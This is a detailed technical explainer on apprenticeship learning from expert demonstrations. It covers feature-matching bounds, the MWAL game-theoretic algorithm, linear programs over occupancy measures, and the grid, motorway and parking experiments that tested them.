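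The formula does not include the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy, because the derivation uses only the range of each feature's total. Learning from a driver who reacts to every nearby car takes no more recordings than learning from one who stays in the middle lane, provided the same features describe what both care about. Kathy Ge's course presentation of Abbeel and Ng's work contrasts this with behavioural cloning, which relies on the policy being simple, while in many tasks the policy is complicated and the reward can be stated briefly.

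The bound is independent of the number of states only if k, the number of features, is too. If a designer gives every state-action pair its own feature, k grows with the number of states. The bound also counts only the expert's recordings and assumes that the transition probabilities are known. It gives a number of recordings that is sufficient but may not be necessary. Other researchers later proved lower bounds on the number needed.

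### Errors that more recordings do not remove

The theorem treats every recording as infinitely long, but real recordings stop after H steps, which lowers each feature's total by at most γ^H/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, 44 steps keep the loss below 0.1 and 66 steps keep it below 0.01. Reducing sampling noise by the same factor of ten would take a hundred times as many recordings, so truncation is the easier error to control. However, averaging over more shortened recordings doesn't correct it, because features are never negative and a shortened recording therefore always understates the total.

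Inexact planning adds a second error. Syed and Schapire, summarising the 2004 analysis, add the planner's shortfall directly to the error bound. Ambainis and Lim require ε to be at least the square root of the shortfall, which looks stricter but differs only in scale. The projection method's weights shrink as the mixture approaches the expert, and a shortfall of 0.01 under weights of length 0.1 is equivalent to a shortfall of 0.1 under weights of length 1. A match within 0.1 therefore needs a planner accurate to about 0.1, measured with weights of length 1.

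The third error arises when the features miss part of the reward. Suppose the true reward is w · φ(s) plus a leftover term whose absolute value never exceeds ε_R. Abbeel and Ng state that the apprentice then falls short of the expert by an additional amount proportional to ε_R. The leftover can change any policy's value by at most ε_R(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε_R/(1 − γ). In the worst case it raises the expert's value and lowers the apprentice's by that much, for an extra loss of 2ε_R/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 this is 200ε_R, where the highest possible value is 100.

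Suppose the guard robot's features don't record doorways, and the building's owner loses 0.2 per step whenever the robot blocks one. An expert who never blocks a doorway and an apprentice that always does can have identical feature expectations for the two rooms. The apprentice is then 0.2 worse on the 0-to-1 scale, within the bound of 0.4, and no number of demonstrations would reveal the problem. Neu and Szepesvári consider it unrealistic to assume that the features are known precisely, as the algorithm requires. The theorem still ensures that a small omission causes a proportionally small loss.

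### A grid with 64 regions

Abbeel and Ng's first experiments used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, or 16,384 states. The agent could try to move in four directions, but each action had a 30 per cent chance of failing and producing a random move. The grid was divided into 64 regions of 16 by 16 cells, each with a feature indicating whether the agent was in it. Each feature had a 10 per cent chance of a positive weight, so a typical reward depended on about six regions. The discount factor was 0.99, and the expert followed an optimal policy.

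With μ_E known exactly, the projection method came closer to the expert slightly faster than the max-margin method, averaged over 40 runs. A further test estimated μ_E from recordings and varied their number from one to 100,000. It compared the algorithm with three simpler ways of using the same recordings:

- "Mimic the expert" repeated the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert act, and moved at random elsewhere.
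- A stochastic parameterised policy chose actions in each region with the frequencies that the expert had shown there.
- A majority-vote policy always took the expert's most frequent action in the region.

The algorithm approached the expert's performance after a few trajectories, far fewer than the other methods needed. The two parameterised policies beat mimicry at first because they generalise from one cell to a whole region, but they never matched the expert's performance because the best action can differ between cells of the same region. Mimicry can match it, but needs demonstrations that cover a large share of the cells.

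For 64 features, the sample bound requires about 100,000 trajectories to guarantee an error of at most a tenth of the scale with 95 per cent probability. For six features, it requires about 6,600. The bound poorly predicts how many trajectories the algorithm needed, but it correctly predicts that fewer features require fewer trajectories. When Abbeel and Ng gave the algorithm a list of the regions with non-zero weights, but not the weights themselves, it learned from fewer trajectories.

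The comparison favours the algorithm in two ways. First, it had the exact transition probabilities and an exact planner, while the three simpler methods used neither, so part of its advantage comes from knowing how the grid works. Abbeel and Ng were open about this choice. They wanted to know how many times an expert must demonstrate a task, and did not use the demonstrations to learn the environment. Second, the reported score is for the best policy in the set the loop returned. Picking out that policy takes either the true reward, which the experimenters had, or a person who can recognise good behaviour.

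### Five ways to drive

The second experiment relied on such a person. On a simulated motorway, the apprentice's car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. It could steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Because it could not slow down, it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a collision. Five of the 15 features recorded the car's lane or roadside position. The other ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in the same lane, from seven car lengths on one side to two on the other, where zero meant a collision.

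One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, which gave 1,200 samples per style at ten samples per second. The "nice" driver put avoiding collisions first and preferred lanes further to the right. The "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible. The third style kept to the right lane and left the road to avoid cars, and the fourth drove off the road on the right and came back to hit cars. The fifth stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars. For each style, the algorithm ran for 30 iterations, planning on a discretised version of the problem, and a person then chose a policy by inspection.

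The published results include the following feature values, given here as demonstrator / learned policy:

| Style | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.133 / 0.090 | 0.203 / 0.229 | 0.598 / 0.604 | 0.066 / 0.076 |
| Nasty | 0.117 / 0.133 | 0.063 / 0.105 | 0.467 / 0.320 | 0.470 / 0.576 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Right lane, nice | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.003 / 0.000 | 0.706 / 0.745 | 0.291 / 0.255 |
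| Right lane, nasty | 0.060 / 0.057 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.003 / 0.000 | 0.291 / 0.267 | 0.706 / 0.733 |
| Middle lane | 0.060 / 0.054 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |

(The two right-lane demonstrations have exactly the same pair of figures in swapped columns, which may be a slip in the published table.)

Abbeel and Ng report that the algorithm reproduced the style in every case, and the collision figures support this. The nasty policy was in a collision 13.3 per cent of the time, slightly more than the demonstrator. It matched the demonstrator less closely in other respects, spending 32 per cent of its time in the middle lane compared with the demonstrator's 47 per cent. On the published features alone, its Euclidean distance from the demonstrator is about 0.19, compared with 0.05 for the nice policy. The apprentice did better than the demonstrator if the demonstrator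 cared only about hitting cars, but worse by 0.147 if the goal was to stay in the middle lane.

The weights behind the chosen policies are mostly as expected, although the theory doesn't guarantee this. Collisions have a weight of +0.234 for the nasty style and −0.077 for the nice one. For the middle-lane style, the weight is 0.813 on the middle lane and only 0.009 on collisions, which fits a driver who ignores other cars.

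Nobody specified a true reward for any of the driving styles, so a policy can't be scored against its demonstrator. The experiment therefore can't confirm the theorems' guarantee that the apprentice performs nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own standard. The evidence for success is that each policy resembles its demonstration, and the person who chose the policies was looking for that resemblance. Abbeel and Ng also didn't test a rival method on the driving task, so we don't know whether behavioural cloning would have done as well with the same two minutes of demonstration.

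### One demonstration against thousands

For the driving test, with 15 features, one recording and δ = 0.05, solving the sample bound for ε gives an allowed error of nearly 14 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound therefore guarantees nothing here, but the learned policies still resembled their teachers.

One reason is that Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for even the most erratic expert. Two guards, for example, could both have feature expectations of (0.5, 0.5). The first changes rooms every few steps, so a single recorded shift already gives an estimate close to (0.5, 0.5). The second tosses a coin at the start of each shift and stays in one room, so a single recording shows (1, 0) or (0, 1). For a total error of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, the bound requires about 1,750 shifts for either guard. The coin-tossing guard needs about 770 to bring the estimate within the required 0.05 with 95 per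 cent probability, so the bound is too high by a factor of little more than two. For the patrolling guard, it is hundreds of times too high.

The drivers were more like the patrolling guard, because two minutes on a busy motorway contain many encounters with other cars, and the driving style is the same in each. The demonstrators' figures are all multiples of 1/1,200, so they appear to be undiscounted shares of the samples, with every sample weighted equally. The theorem still treats the whole recording as a single draw.

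The bound must also hold for every permitted reward, even those the demonstration makes implausible. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how loose this makes the bound. They ran the projection method on 200 random 9-by-9 grids with eight features and γ = 0.9, and computed Syed and Schapire's version of the guarantee. The bound on the loss was 142.59 with one demonstration and 47.53 with nine, although no two policies in these grids can differ in value by more than 10.

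Their alternative is Bayesian. It assumes that the expert chooses better actions with higher probability, and draws many rewards in proportion to how well each explains the demonstrated actions. For every sampled reward it computes how far the apprentice's policy falls short of the best one, and then reports a cautious estimate of the 95th percentile of these losses. The result was 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine, and it was a valid upper limit on the true loss in 98 per cent of cases. By their calculation, the worst-case bound needs 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. (The formula in their appendix gives about 11,800 for these settings, which hardly alters the comparison.)

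*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) used a related method to let a robot determine when it had seen enough demonstrations. On 5-by-5 grids with four features, the robot's estimate of the remaining loss came close to zero within five or six demonstrations.

The savings depend on the assumption about the expert. Hoeffding's inequality needs no such assumption, so it applies to a careless expert as well as a perfect one. When Brown and Niekum made the expert act at random a fifth of the time but set their method to treat the demonstrations as highly reliable, its upper bounds on the loss were often below the true value.

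Their own driving test exposes a different weakness in judging policies by feature distance. The single demonstration changed lanes at random and avoided all collisions. Measured by the largest gap on any one feature, a policy that deliberately hit cars was closer to this demonstration (4.11) than a safe policy that preferred the right lane (5.51). A car is always in some lane but only occasionally in a collision, so the gap in lane use was larger than the gap in collisions. The Bayesian method also considered which actions the driver chose near other cars, and it ranked the safe policy first, with a possible loss of 0.85 compared with 2.44 for the reckless one. A close match on every feature would rule out the reckless policy, but a loose match might not, so the human inspection in the 2004 experiment was a useful safeguard.

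### Parking a robotic car

*Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation* (Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues, 2008) applied the approach to a robotic car, four years after the simulated motorway experiment. Path planners for these cars score each candidate path by a weighted combination of penalty terms, and engineers usually tune the weights by hand. In Ge's presentation of Abbeel and Ng's work, the terms for the parking task are the path's curvature, its smoothness, its distance from obstacles and its alignment with the main directions of the lot.

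A driver demonstrated the task in one car park, and the algorithm learned cost weights from those trajectories. The planner then used the weights in a different car park, with a new starting point and destination. The experiments covered three driving styles: nice, sloppy, and one in which the driver was willing to reverse. Abbeel and colleagues report that a few demonstrations were enough for the algorithm to infer good trade-offs between the costs.

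Changing the car park takes this application outside the 2004 guarantee. In a new car park the planner is guided only by the weights, so good driving there depends on whether the weights capture some of what the driver wanted.

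## The game version of 2007 and the multiplicative weights algorithm

Syed and Schapire objected in 2007 that an apprentice that matches the expert's feature expectations performs close to the expert's level even when the expert is poor. They looked for an algorithm that could outperform a poor expert without needing a human to choose among its policies.

### A game over policies and weights

The 2007 game version changed two assumptions by letting features take values from −1 to 1 and requiring the unknown weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. With non-negative weights, increasing a feature's value never lowers the reward, so the designer has to give each feature the right sign. In a driving task, for example, the collision feature must be higher when there is no collision.

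The apprentice picks a mixed policy ψ and an opponent picks the weights w. The apprentice's payoff is its lead over the expert under those weights, w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E. The opponent's payoff is the negative of that lead, which makes the game zero-sum. The value of the game is

v* = max_ψ min_w [ w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E ].

The opponent is hypothetical and represents the apprentice's ignorance of the reward. If a policy's value exceeds the expert's by v* under the worst weights, it exceeds the expert's by at least v* under the true weights.

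A weighted average of k numbers is never below the smallest of them, so the worst weights put everything on the feature where the apprentice's lead is smallest. Syed and colleagues therefore write the value as

v* = max_ψ min_i [ μ_i(ψ) − μ_{E,i} ],

where i runs over the features. The apprentice tries to make its smallest lead as large as possible.

This would be of little use if v* could be negative. In the definition, the apprentice commits to a policy and the opponent then replies with the worst weights. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that the order makes no difference in a zero-sum game with randomised choices, so

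v* = min_w max_ψ [ w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E ].

Here the apprentice replies to weights it can see. It faces an ordinary MDP with reward w · φ(s), and every MDP has an optimal deterministic policy, which does at least as well as the expert. Since this is true for every w, v* is at least 0. (If the apprentice could choose any policy whatever, it could copy the expert for a lead of exactly 0. Syed and Schapire need the theorem because their apprentice mixes deterministic policies, while the expert may randomise in every state.)

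### The guard finds a doorway

The patrolling expert in the guard example has feature expectations (0.5, 0.5). So far, the robot could watch only one room well at a time. Now suppose it can stand in a doorway with a fair view of both rooms, which gives it feature expectations (0.7, 0.6).

Standing in the doorway beats the expert by 0.2 on room 1 and by 0.1 on room 2, so it secures a lead of 0.1. A little time in room 2 raises the smaller lead at the cost of the larger. If the robot chooses the doorway ten times as often as room 2, its feature expectations are

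(10 × (0.7, 0.6) + (0, 1)) / 11 = (7/11, 7/11),

or about 0.636 on both features, a lead of 0.136.

No mixture guarantees more, because the opponent can choose the weights (4/11, 7/11). Under those weights, the doorway and room 2 each earn 7/11, room 1 earns 4/11 and the corridor earns nothing, while the expert earns 0.5. This limits any apprentice's lead to 7/11 − 1/2, so v* is about 0.136. A mixture that matches the expert earns 0.5 under every permitted weighting.

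### The MWAL algorithm

Linear programming can solve any zero-sum game whose payoffs fit in a table. The table for this game would need a column for every deterministic policy, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. But the table would have only k rows, one for each feature the opponent can put all the weight on.

In *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1996) analysed a rule for repeated games that suits a game of this shape. The player keeps one weight per row and, after each round, multiplies it by a factor that depends on how badly that row would have done. Syed and Schapire applied the version in Freund and Schapire's *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999) and named the result MWAL, for Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning. MWAL's inputs are the MDP without its reward, the features, an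 estimate μ̂_E of the expert's feature expectations and a number of rounds T.

1. Set β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)), which is slightly below 1 when T is large.
2. Give every feature the number W_i = 1.
3. Divide each W_i by their sum to get the weights w.
4. Solve the MDP for the reward w · φ(s) and call the resulting policy π_t.
5. Compute its feature expectations, μ_t.
6. Give each feature the score x_i = ((1 − γ)(μ_{t,i} − μ̂_{E,i}) + 2)/4.
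7. Multiply each W_i by β raised to the power x_i, and return to step 3 until T rounds are complete.
8. Return the mixed policy that gives each of π₁ to π_T the probability 1/T.

Step 6 scores the apprentice against the expert on each feature, from 0 to 1, with higher scores where the apprentice does better. Because β is below 1, a higher score shrinks W_i more. Weight therefore shifts towards the features on which the latest policy compares badly with the expert, and these features count for more when the next policy is chosen.

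Steps 4 and 5 are also the expensive steps in each round of the projection method. MWAL needs no quadratic program afterwards, since every policy gets the same probability. (A linear program from 2008 solves the same game directly and usually faster.)

For the guard, the weights start at (0.5, 0.5), and the best policy is the doorway, which earns 0.65. Its lead over the expert is larger on room 1, so weight shifts towards room 2. Once room 2 has more than 7/11 of the weight, the planner returns "stay in room 2", and weight shifts back towards room 1. A round in room 2 moves the weights ten times as far as a round in the doorway, so the planner settles into ten rounds of doorway for each round of room 2, the same proportions as in the best mixture.

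The early rounds delay convergence. With T = 1,000, the first 613 rounds all return the doorway, and the final mixture has feature expectations of about (0.675, 0.614). Its smallest lead is 0.114, which is 0.022 below v*. With T = 10,000, the shortfall is 0.007.

### Why the average policy is good enough

The guarantee follows from combining the two players' strategies. The apprentice always plays a best response, which is the optimal policy for the current weights. The opponent uses a no-regret algorithm, a rule for repeated choices whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The opponent's loss in round t is w_t · x_t, the weighted average of that round's scores.

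The opponent's half of the proof follows the sum S of the numbers W_i, which starts at k. Each round multiplies it by

Σ w_{t,i} β^{x_{t,i}} ≤ 1 − (1 − β) w_t · x_t ≤ exp( −(1 − β) w_t · x_t ).

The first inequality holds because the curve β^x lies below the straight line joining its values at x = 0 and x = 1. The second uses 1 − z ≤ e^(−z). After T rounds, S is at most k exp(−(1 − β) Σ_t w_t · x_t). It is also at least as large as each W_i, which by then equals β raised to the sum of that feature's scores. Comparing the two and taking logarithms gives, for every feature i,

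(1 − β) Σ_t w_t · x_t ≤ ln(1/β) Σ_t x_{t,i} + ln k.

Dividing by (1 − β)T, inserting the value of β from step 1 and using the inequality ln(1/β) ≤ (1 − β²)/(2β) turns this into

average of w_t · x_t ≤ smallest average score of any feature + Δ, where Δ = √(2 ln k / T) + (ln k)/T.

This is Freund and Schapire's regret bound. It holds for any sequence of policies, and Δ shrinks towards zero as T grows.

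For the apprentice's half, π_t is a best response to w_t, so its lead under w_t is the largest any policy can achieve. By the minimax theorem, v* is the minimum of this largest lead over all weights. The lead in every round is therefore at least v*, and so is the average.

To combine the halves, convert scores back into values, which multiplies differences by 4/(1 − γ). The average of the μ_t is μ(ψ), the feature expectations of the returned mixture. With exact planning and an exact μ_E,

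v* ≤ average of w_t · (μ_t − μ_E)
≤ min_w w · (μ(ψ) − μ_E) + 4Δ/(1 − γ)
≤ V(ψ) − V(π_E) + 4Δ/(1 − γ).

The last step holds because the minimum is taken over a set that includes the true weights. Rearranging gives the guarantee V(ψ) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − ε, where ε = 4Δ/(1 − γ). This guarantee sets no upper limit on V(ψ) based on the expert's value.

In the guard's run with T = 1,000, the proof guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.152 on the 0-to-1 scale, about seven times the actual shortfall. Δ shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T, and Zahavy and colleagues point out that methods of this type need a number of rounds at least proportional to 1/ε².

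### How many rounds and recordings

Syed and Schapire's full theorem also covers sampling noise, imperfect planning and missing features. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mixture satisfies V(ψ) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − ε if

T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²) and m ≥ 2/(ε′(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ),

where m is the number of recorded trajectories and

ε′ = ( ε − (2ε_F + ε_P + 2ε_H + 2ε_R/(1 − γ)) ) / 3.

ε′ is the error allowed for each remaining source after subtracting the other errors from ε. Those other errors come from computing a policy's feature expectations (ε_F), the planner's shortfall (ε_P), cutting the recordings short (ε_H) and the part of the reward that the features cannot express (ε_R). The result is divided by 3 because the sampling error counts twice in the proof and the regret once. If ε′ is not positive, no amount of data or computation is enough. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, an ε_R of 0.05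 alone reduces ε′ to zero.

The constant in the bound on T is too small. The complete proof, in Syed's *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards* (2010), divides the regret by 1 − γ but leaves out the factor of 4 that comes from the score in step 6. Restoring this factor changes the bound to T ≥ 72 ln k/(ε′(1 − γ))², which is sixteen times as many rounds but depends on k in the same way.

For γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and no errors apart from sampling and regret, the corrected bound is about 149,000 rounds with ten features and 298,000 with 100. The 2004 bound, with half of ε reserved for sampling, gives about 66,000 and 848,000. MWAL's advantage is therefore in how the bound grows, and at ten features the older bound is actually lower. (If every feature stays between 0 and 1, as in 2004, step 6 can divide by 2 instead of 4, which cuts MWAL's figures to a quarter.)

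The number of recorded trajectories needed improves more clearly. With δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 10,800 trajectories for ten features and 14,900 for 100, compared with 12,000 and 166,000 in the 2004 theorem. The difference arises because the 2007 proof measures the error separately for each feature. Under any permitted weights, the error in the expert's value cannot exceed the largest error on a single feature, so the accuracy required for each feature stays the same as k grows. The 2004 proof uses Euclidean distance, which requires greater accuracy for each feature as k grows, and this produces the factor k.

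### What the signs contribute

The guard can beat the expert only because the designer has ruled out negative weights. Suppose the person in room 2 wants privacy, so the true weights are (0, −1). The expert then earns −0.5 and the game's best mixture earns −0.636, so the apprentice does worse than the expert by 0.136, the same amount it was supposed to gain.

When the sign of a feature is uncertain, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. The apprentice's lead on one is then the negative of its lead on the other, so the smaller lead, and therefore v*, is never above 0. Since v* is also never below 0, it must equal 0. Any policy that achieves this value must match the expert exactly on that feature.

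Adding the negative of every feature, plus one feature that is always 0, recovers the full class of rewards from 2004 with 2k + 1 features. The apprentice then has to match the expert's feature expectations again. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) describes MWAL as minimising the largest gap between apprentice and expert on any coordinate. This is accurate when both signs of each feature are included, but when the signs are known, only the apprentice's shortfalls matter.

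A single feature whose sign is uncertain is enough to reduce v* to 0, even when the apprentice could still improve on the expert. If the guard's designer adds only the negative of the room 2 feature, the apprentice must keep its score for room 2 at 0.5. It could still reach (0.75, 0.5) by choosing the doorway five times as often as room 1, but by the game's value this is no better than matching the expert at (0.5, 0.5).

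Syed's thesis studies a stricter criterion, lexicographic optimality, that separates such policies. Among the policies whose smallest lead is largest, it selects those whose second-smallest lead is largest, and so on through the features. Syed proves that the multiplicative weights algorithm converges to such a policy under certain technical conditions.

Syed shows that the best strategy can also depend on the units of the features, and asks whether an apprentice would drive differently if its designer recorded speed in kilometres per hour instead of miles per hour. If the guard's designer again records attention to room 2 on a scale from 0 to 0.1, leads on room 2 are ten times smaller, so the apprentice shifts attention toward room 2 to increase them. The best mixture moves from (0.636, 0.636) to about (0.52, 0.70), measured on the original scale. In any units, an exact solution is at least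 as good as the expert on every feature.

Omitted features are another danger, because a positive v* proves an improvement only on the features the designer included. If the robot's new post blocks the doorway, with the unrecorded penalty of 0.2 per step from the earlier example, the best mixture loses 0.182 on average, more than the 0.136 it gained.

A designer may know more than signs and have a guess at the whole cost function. In *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, Junca and Leiva (2025) add a penalty to the min-max problem that keeps the learned cost near such a guess. They designed this version for experts who are not optimal. Without the penalty, it reduces to an earlier min-max formulation of apprenticeship learning.

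### Playing without an expert

MWAL also works when there are no demonstrations. Setting μ_E to zero changes the apprentice's goal from the largest lead over the expert to the largest value under the worst weights:

v* = max_ψ min_w w · μ(ψ).

The bound on T has the same form, and the errors from sampling and truncating the expert's recordings disappear. This v* can be negative because there is no expert whose performance the apprentice can match.

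For the guard, the solution is again ten parts doorway to one part room 2, because the expert's scores on the two features are equal and subtracting them takes the same amount from each. In general the two versions have different solutions. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, give an example with two routes and two possible rewards. The expert takes the top route, which earns 100 under the first reward and 70 under the second. The bottom route earns 90 under both. An apprentice that compares itself with the expert must take the top route, because the bottom one falls 10 short under the first reward. An apprentice without an expert takes the bottom route, because its worst result is 90, compared with 70 for the top route.

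Huang and colleagues prefer the bottom route, but they still use the demonstrations to exclude every reward under which the expert would fall too far short of the best policy. They then maximise the worst value over the remaining rewards. In their example, they allow the expert a shortfall of 25. The expert falls short by only 20 under the second reward, so both rewards remain possible.

The choice between the routes depends on that allowance. The top route is better whenever the first reward has more than two-thirds of the weight, and a perfectly optimal expert would choose it only if the weight were at least two-thirds. In that case the top route earns at least 90, and the bottom route is never better. The bottom route is safer only if the expert may have made a sizeable mistake.

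Their version also needs a different algorithm. Multiplicative weights would need a separate number for each corner of the region of rewards consistent with an expert, and that region can have exponentially many corners. In Syed and Schapire's game, the opponent has only k corners to choose from.

### A fast driver, a bad driver and no driver

Syed and Schapire compared MWAL with the projection method on a simulated three-lane motorway similar to the one from 2004. They used three features, each defined so that higher values are better. The collision feature was 0 during contact with another car and 1/2 otherwise, and the off-road feature was 0 on the grass and 1/2 otherwise. The speed feature was 1/2, 3/4 or 1 for slow, medium or fast driving. The fast expert drove at top speed and ignored collisions, while the bad expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

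| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection, from fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, from fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection, from bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, from bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

MWAL's policy is better than the bad expert on all three features, so it is better under every permitted weighting and the comparison doesn't need a true reward. It is better than the fast expert on collisions and equal on the other two features. The later paper *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* (2022) has a related goal, which is to use demonstrations of varying quality to learn behaviour unambiguously better than all of them.

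Syed's thesis explains why the apprentice that learns from the fast expert still hits cars. The opponent could put all the weight on speed, and any slower policy would then do worse than the expert. Without an expert, driving faster would make some collisions unavoidable, and the opponent could put all the weight on collisions.

The guarantee explains only part of these results. The fast expert already drives at the highest possible speed, so no policy can beat it on that feature, and v* is 0. A perfect copy of the expert would therefore satisfy the theorem, yet MWAL more than halved the collisions. Without an expert, slow driving with no accidents would score 1/2 on every feature. Medium speed raises only the speed score, so the smallest score is still 1/2, but MWAL produced the faster policy.

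A likely reason is that multiplying by powers of β never reduces a weight to zero, so in every round the planner still gains a little from fewer collisions or higher speed, even when that feature doesn't determine v*. Lexicographic optimality would favour the same choices.

The experiment is small, and it favours MWAL because the projection method doesn't use the features' signs. The signs also determine what counts as success. Abbeel and Ng counted it a success when their apprentice learned to hit cars from the "nasty" driver, whereas Syed and Schapire treated the bad driver's collisions as mistakes for the apprentice to correct. One cannot tell from the recordings which interpretation is right, and the designer decided that beforehand by choosing the sign of the collision feature.

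## The linear programming version of 2008

In 2007, Syed and Schapire ruled out solving their game by linear programming because the program would need one variable for every deterministic policy. A year later, Syed and colleagues avoided this by using the occupancy measure as the unknown. The program then needs only one variable per state-action pair, and the feature expectations are linear in these variables.

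The ideas behind the 2008 version were older. In *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions*, Manne (1960) used an inventory problem to show that linear programming can optimise decisions made over time. At the end of their 2004 paper, Abbeel and Ng suggested that a linear program over visits might give another apprenticeship algorithm, but they expected exact solutions to be feasible only for small MDPs.

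### Visits in, visits out

Let x(s, a) be the discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. Let α(s) be the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in s′. An agent can be in s only because it started there or because it has just moved there, so any occupancy measure satisfies

Σ_a x(s, a) = α(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every state s,

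x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every pair.

These are the Bellman flow constraints. The left side counts all visits to s. The right side adds the starts in s to the arrivals from all states, including s itself. The arrivals are multiplied by γ because each happens one step after the visit it came from. Summing the equation over all states shows that the total number of visits equals 1 plus γ times itself, so it is always 1/(1 − γ).

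For example, suppose a robot starts in room 1 of two rooms and can either stay or switch rooms at each step, with γ = 0.9. The constraints are

x(1, stay) + x(1, switch) = 1 + 0.9 [ x(1, stay) + x(2, switch) ],

x(2, stay) + x(2, switch) = 0.9 [ x(2, stay) + x(1, switch) ].

A robot that never moves has x(1, stay) = 10 and zeros elsewhere. A robot that switches at once and then stays in room 2 has x(1, switch) = 1 and x(2, stay) = 9. Both satisfy the constraints.

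The constraints in *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning* (2022) are one equation per state and one inequality per state-action pair. Together they enclose a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the corners are the deterministic policies and that maximising a fixed reward always leads to a corner. The same problem is not convex in the action probabilities, because changing the action in one state also changes how often the agent reaches the others.

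### From visits back to a policy

An apprentice that searches over x needs to know that every solution of the constraints belongs to some policy. Syed and colleagues prove that it does, and that dividing by the total visits to each state recovers the policy:

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_{a′} x(s, a′).

For the proof, take any solution x and let π be the policy that this formula produces. Multiplying both sides of the flow constraint by π(a | s) gives

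x(s, a) = π(a | s) [ α(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) ].

The true occupancy measure of π satisfies the same equations, since the visits to a pair are the visits to its state times the probability of the action. It remains to show that these equations have only one solution. Let d be the difference between two solutions. The start probabilities cancel, which leaves

d(s, a) = γ π(a | s) Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′).

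Take absolute values and add up over all pairs. Because the action probabilities and the transition probabilities each sum to 1, the result is Σ|d| ≤ γ Σ|d|. With γ below 1, this is possible only if d is zero everywhere. So x is the occupancy measure of π. (Syed and colleagues prove uniqueness through a property of the equations' matrix, strict diagonal dominance, which rests on the same sums.)

The formula is undefined in states with no visits, where it divides zero by zero. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) points out that, in problems with a fixed number of steps, any action can be chosen in these states without changing the occupancy measure. The same is true with discounting. The choice is harmless as long as the transition model is correct, but if the model is slightly wrong, the agent may reach such a state and take an arbitrary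 action.

### One stationary policy in place of many

The max-margin, projection and MWAL algorithms can all produce mixed policies, which Syed calls unnatural. A mixed policy's guarantees hold only on average over the random choice of component policy at the start, and when the component policies differ greatly, it is hard to describe what the apprentice will do.

The flow constraints offer a way out. Because they are linear, a weighted average of occupancy measures also satisfies them. If a mixed policy chooses π_j with probability λ_j, and x_j is the occupancy measure of π_j, the conversion takes two steps:

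1. Compute the average x̂(s, a) = Σ_j λ_j x_j(s, a).
2. Divide x̂(s, a) by the total of x̂ in state s to get the probability of action a.

The resulting stationary policy has occupancy measure x̂, so it has the same value as the mixed policy under every reward, including rewards that the features cannot express. The conversion needs no information about the true reward.

In the two-room example, a fair coin toss between never moving and switching at once gives an average occupancy measure of x(1, stay) = 5, x(1, switch) = 0.5 and x(2, stay) = 4.5. The stationary policy therefore stays in room 1 with probability 5/5.5 = 10/11, switches with probability 1/11, and never leaves room 2. Its expected discounted time in room 1 is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 10/11) = 5.5, the same as for the coin toss.

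Averaging the action probabilities would give a different result. One policy always stays in room 1 and the other always leaves, so the averaged policy would leave with probability 1/2. Its time in room 1 would be 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8 instead of 5.5. Averaging goes wrong because it gives both policies equal weight in room 1, although the one that stays makes ten times as many visits there. If a step in room 1 is worth 0.8 and a step in room 2 is worth 0.2, the coin toss earns 5.3 and the averaged policy about 3.1.

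Averages of action probabilities are also hard to optimise. In *Optimizing over a Restricted Policy Class in MDPs*, Banijamali, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that finding the best such average of a given set of policies is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known or expected. They give an efficient approximate method for policies whose occupancy measures overlap heavily. Finding the best mixed policy from the same set is trivial, because no mixture does better than the best single policy in the set.

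The converted policy waits in room 1 for 11 steps on average and then stays in room 2, rather than patrolling. Its expected totals match those of the coin toss, but an individual run can look quite different.

Syed and colleagues built the conversion into MWAL-Dual, a version of MWAL. In each round, a linear program finds the occupancy measure x_t of the best policy for the current weights. Summing the features weighted by x_t gives that policy's feature expectations. At the end, the algorithm averages all the x_t and normalises once. MWAL's guarantee still holds because the conversion doesn't change the value. The same conversion works for the mixtures from 2004.

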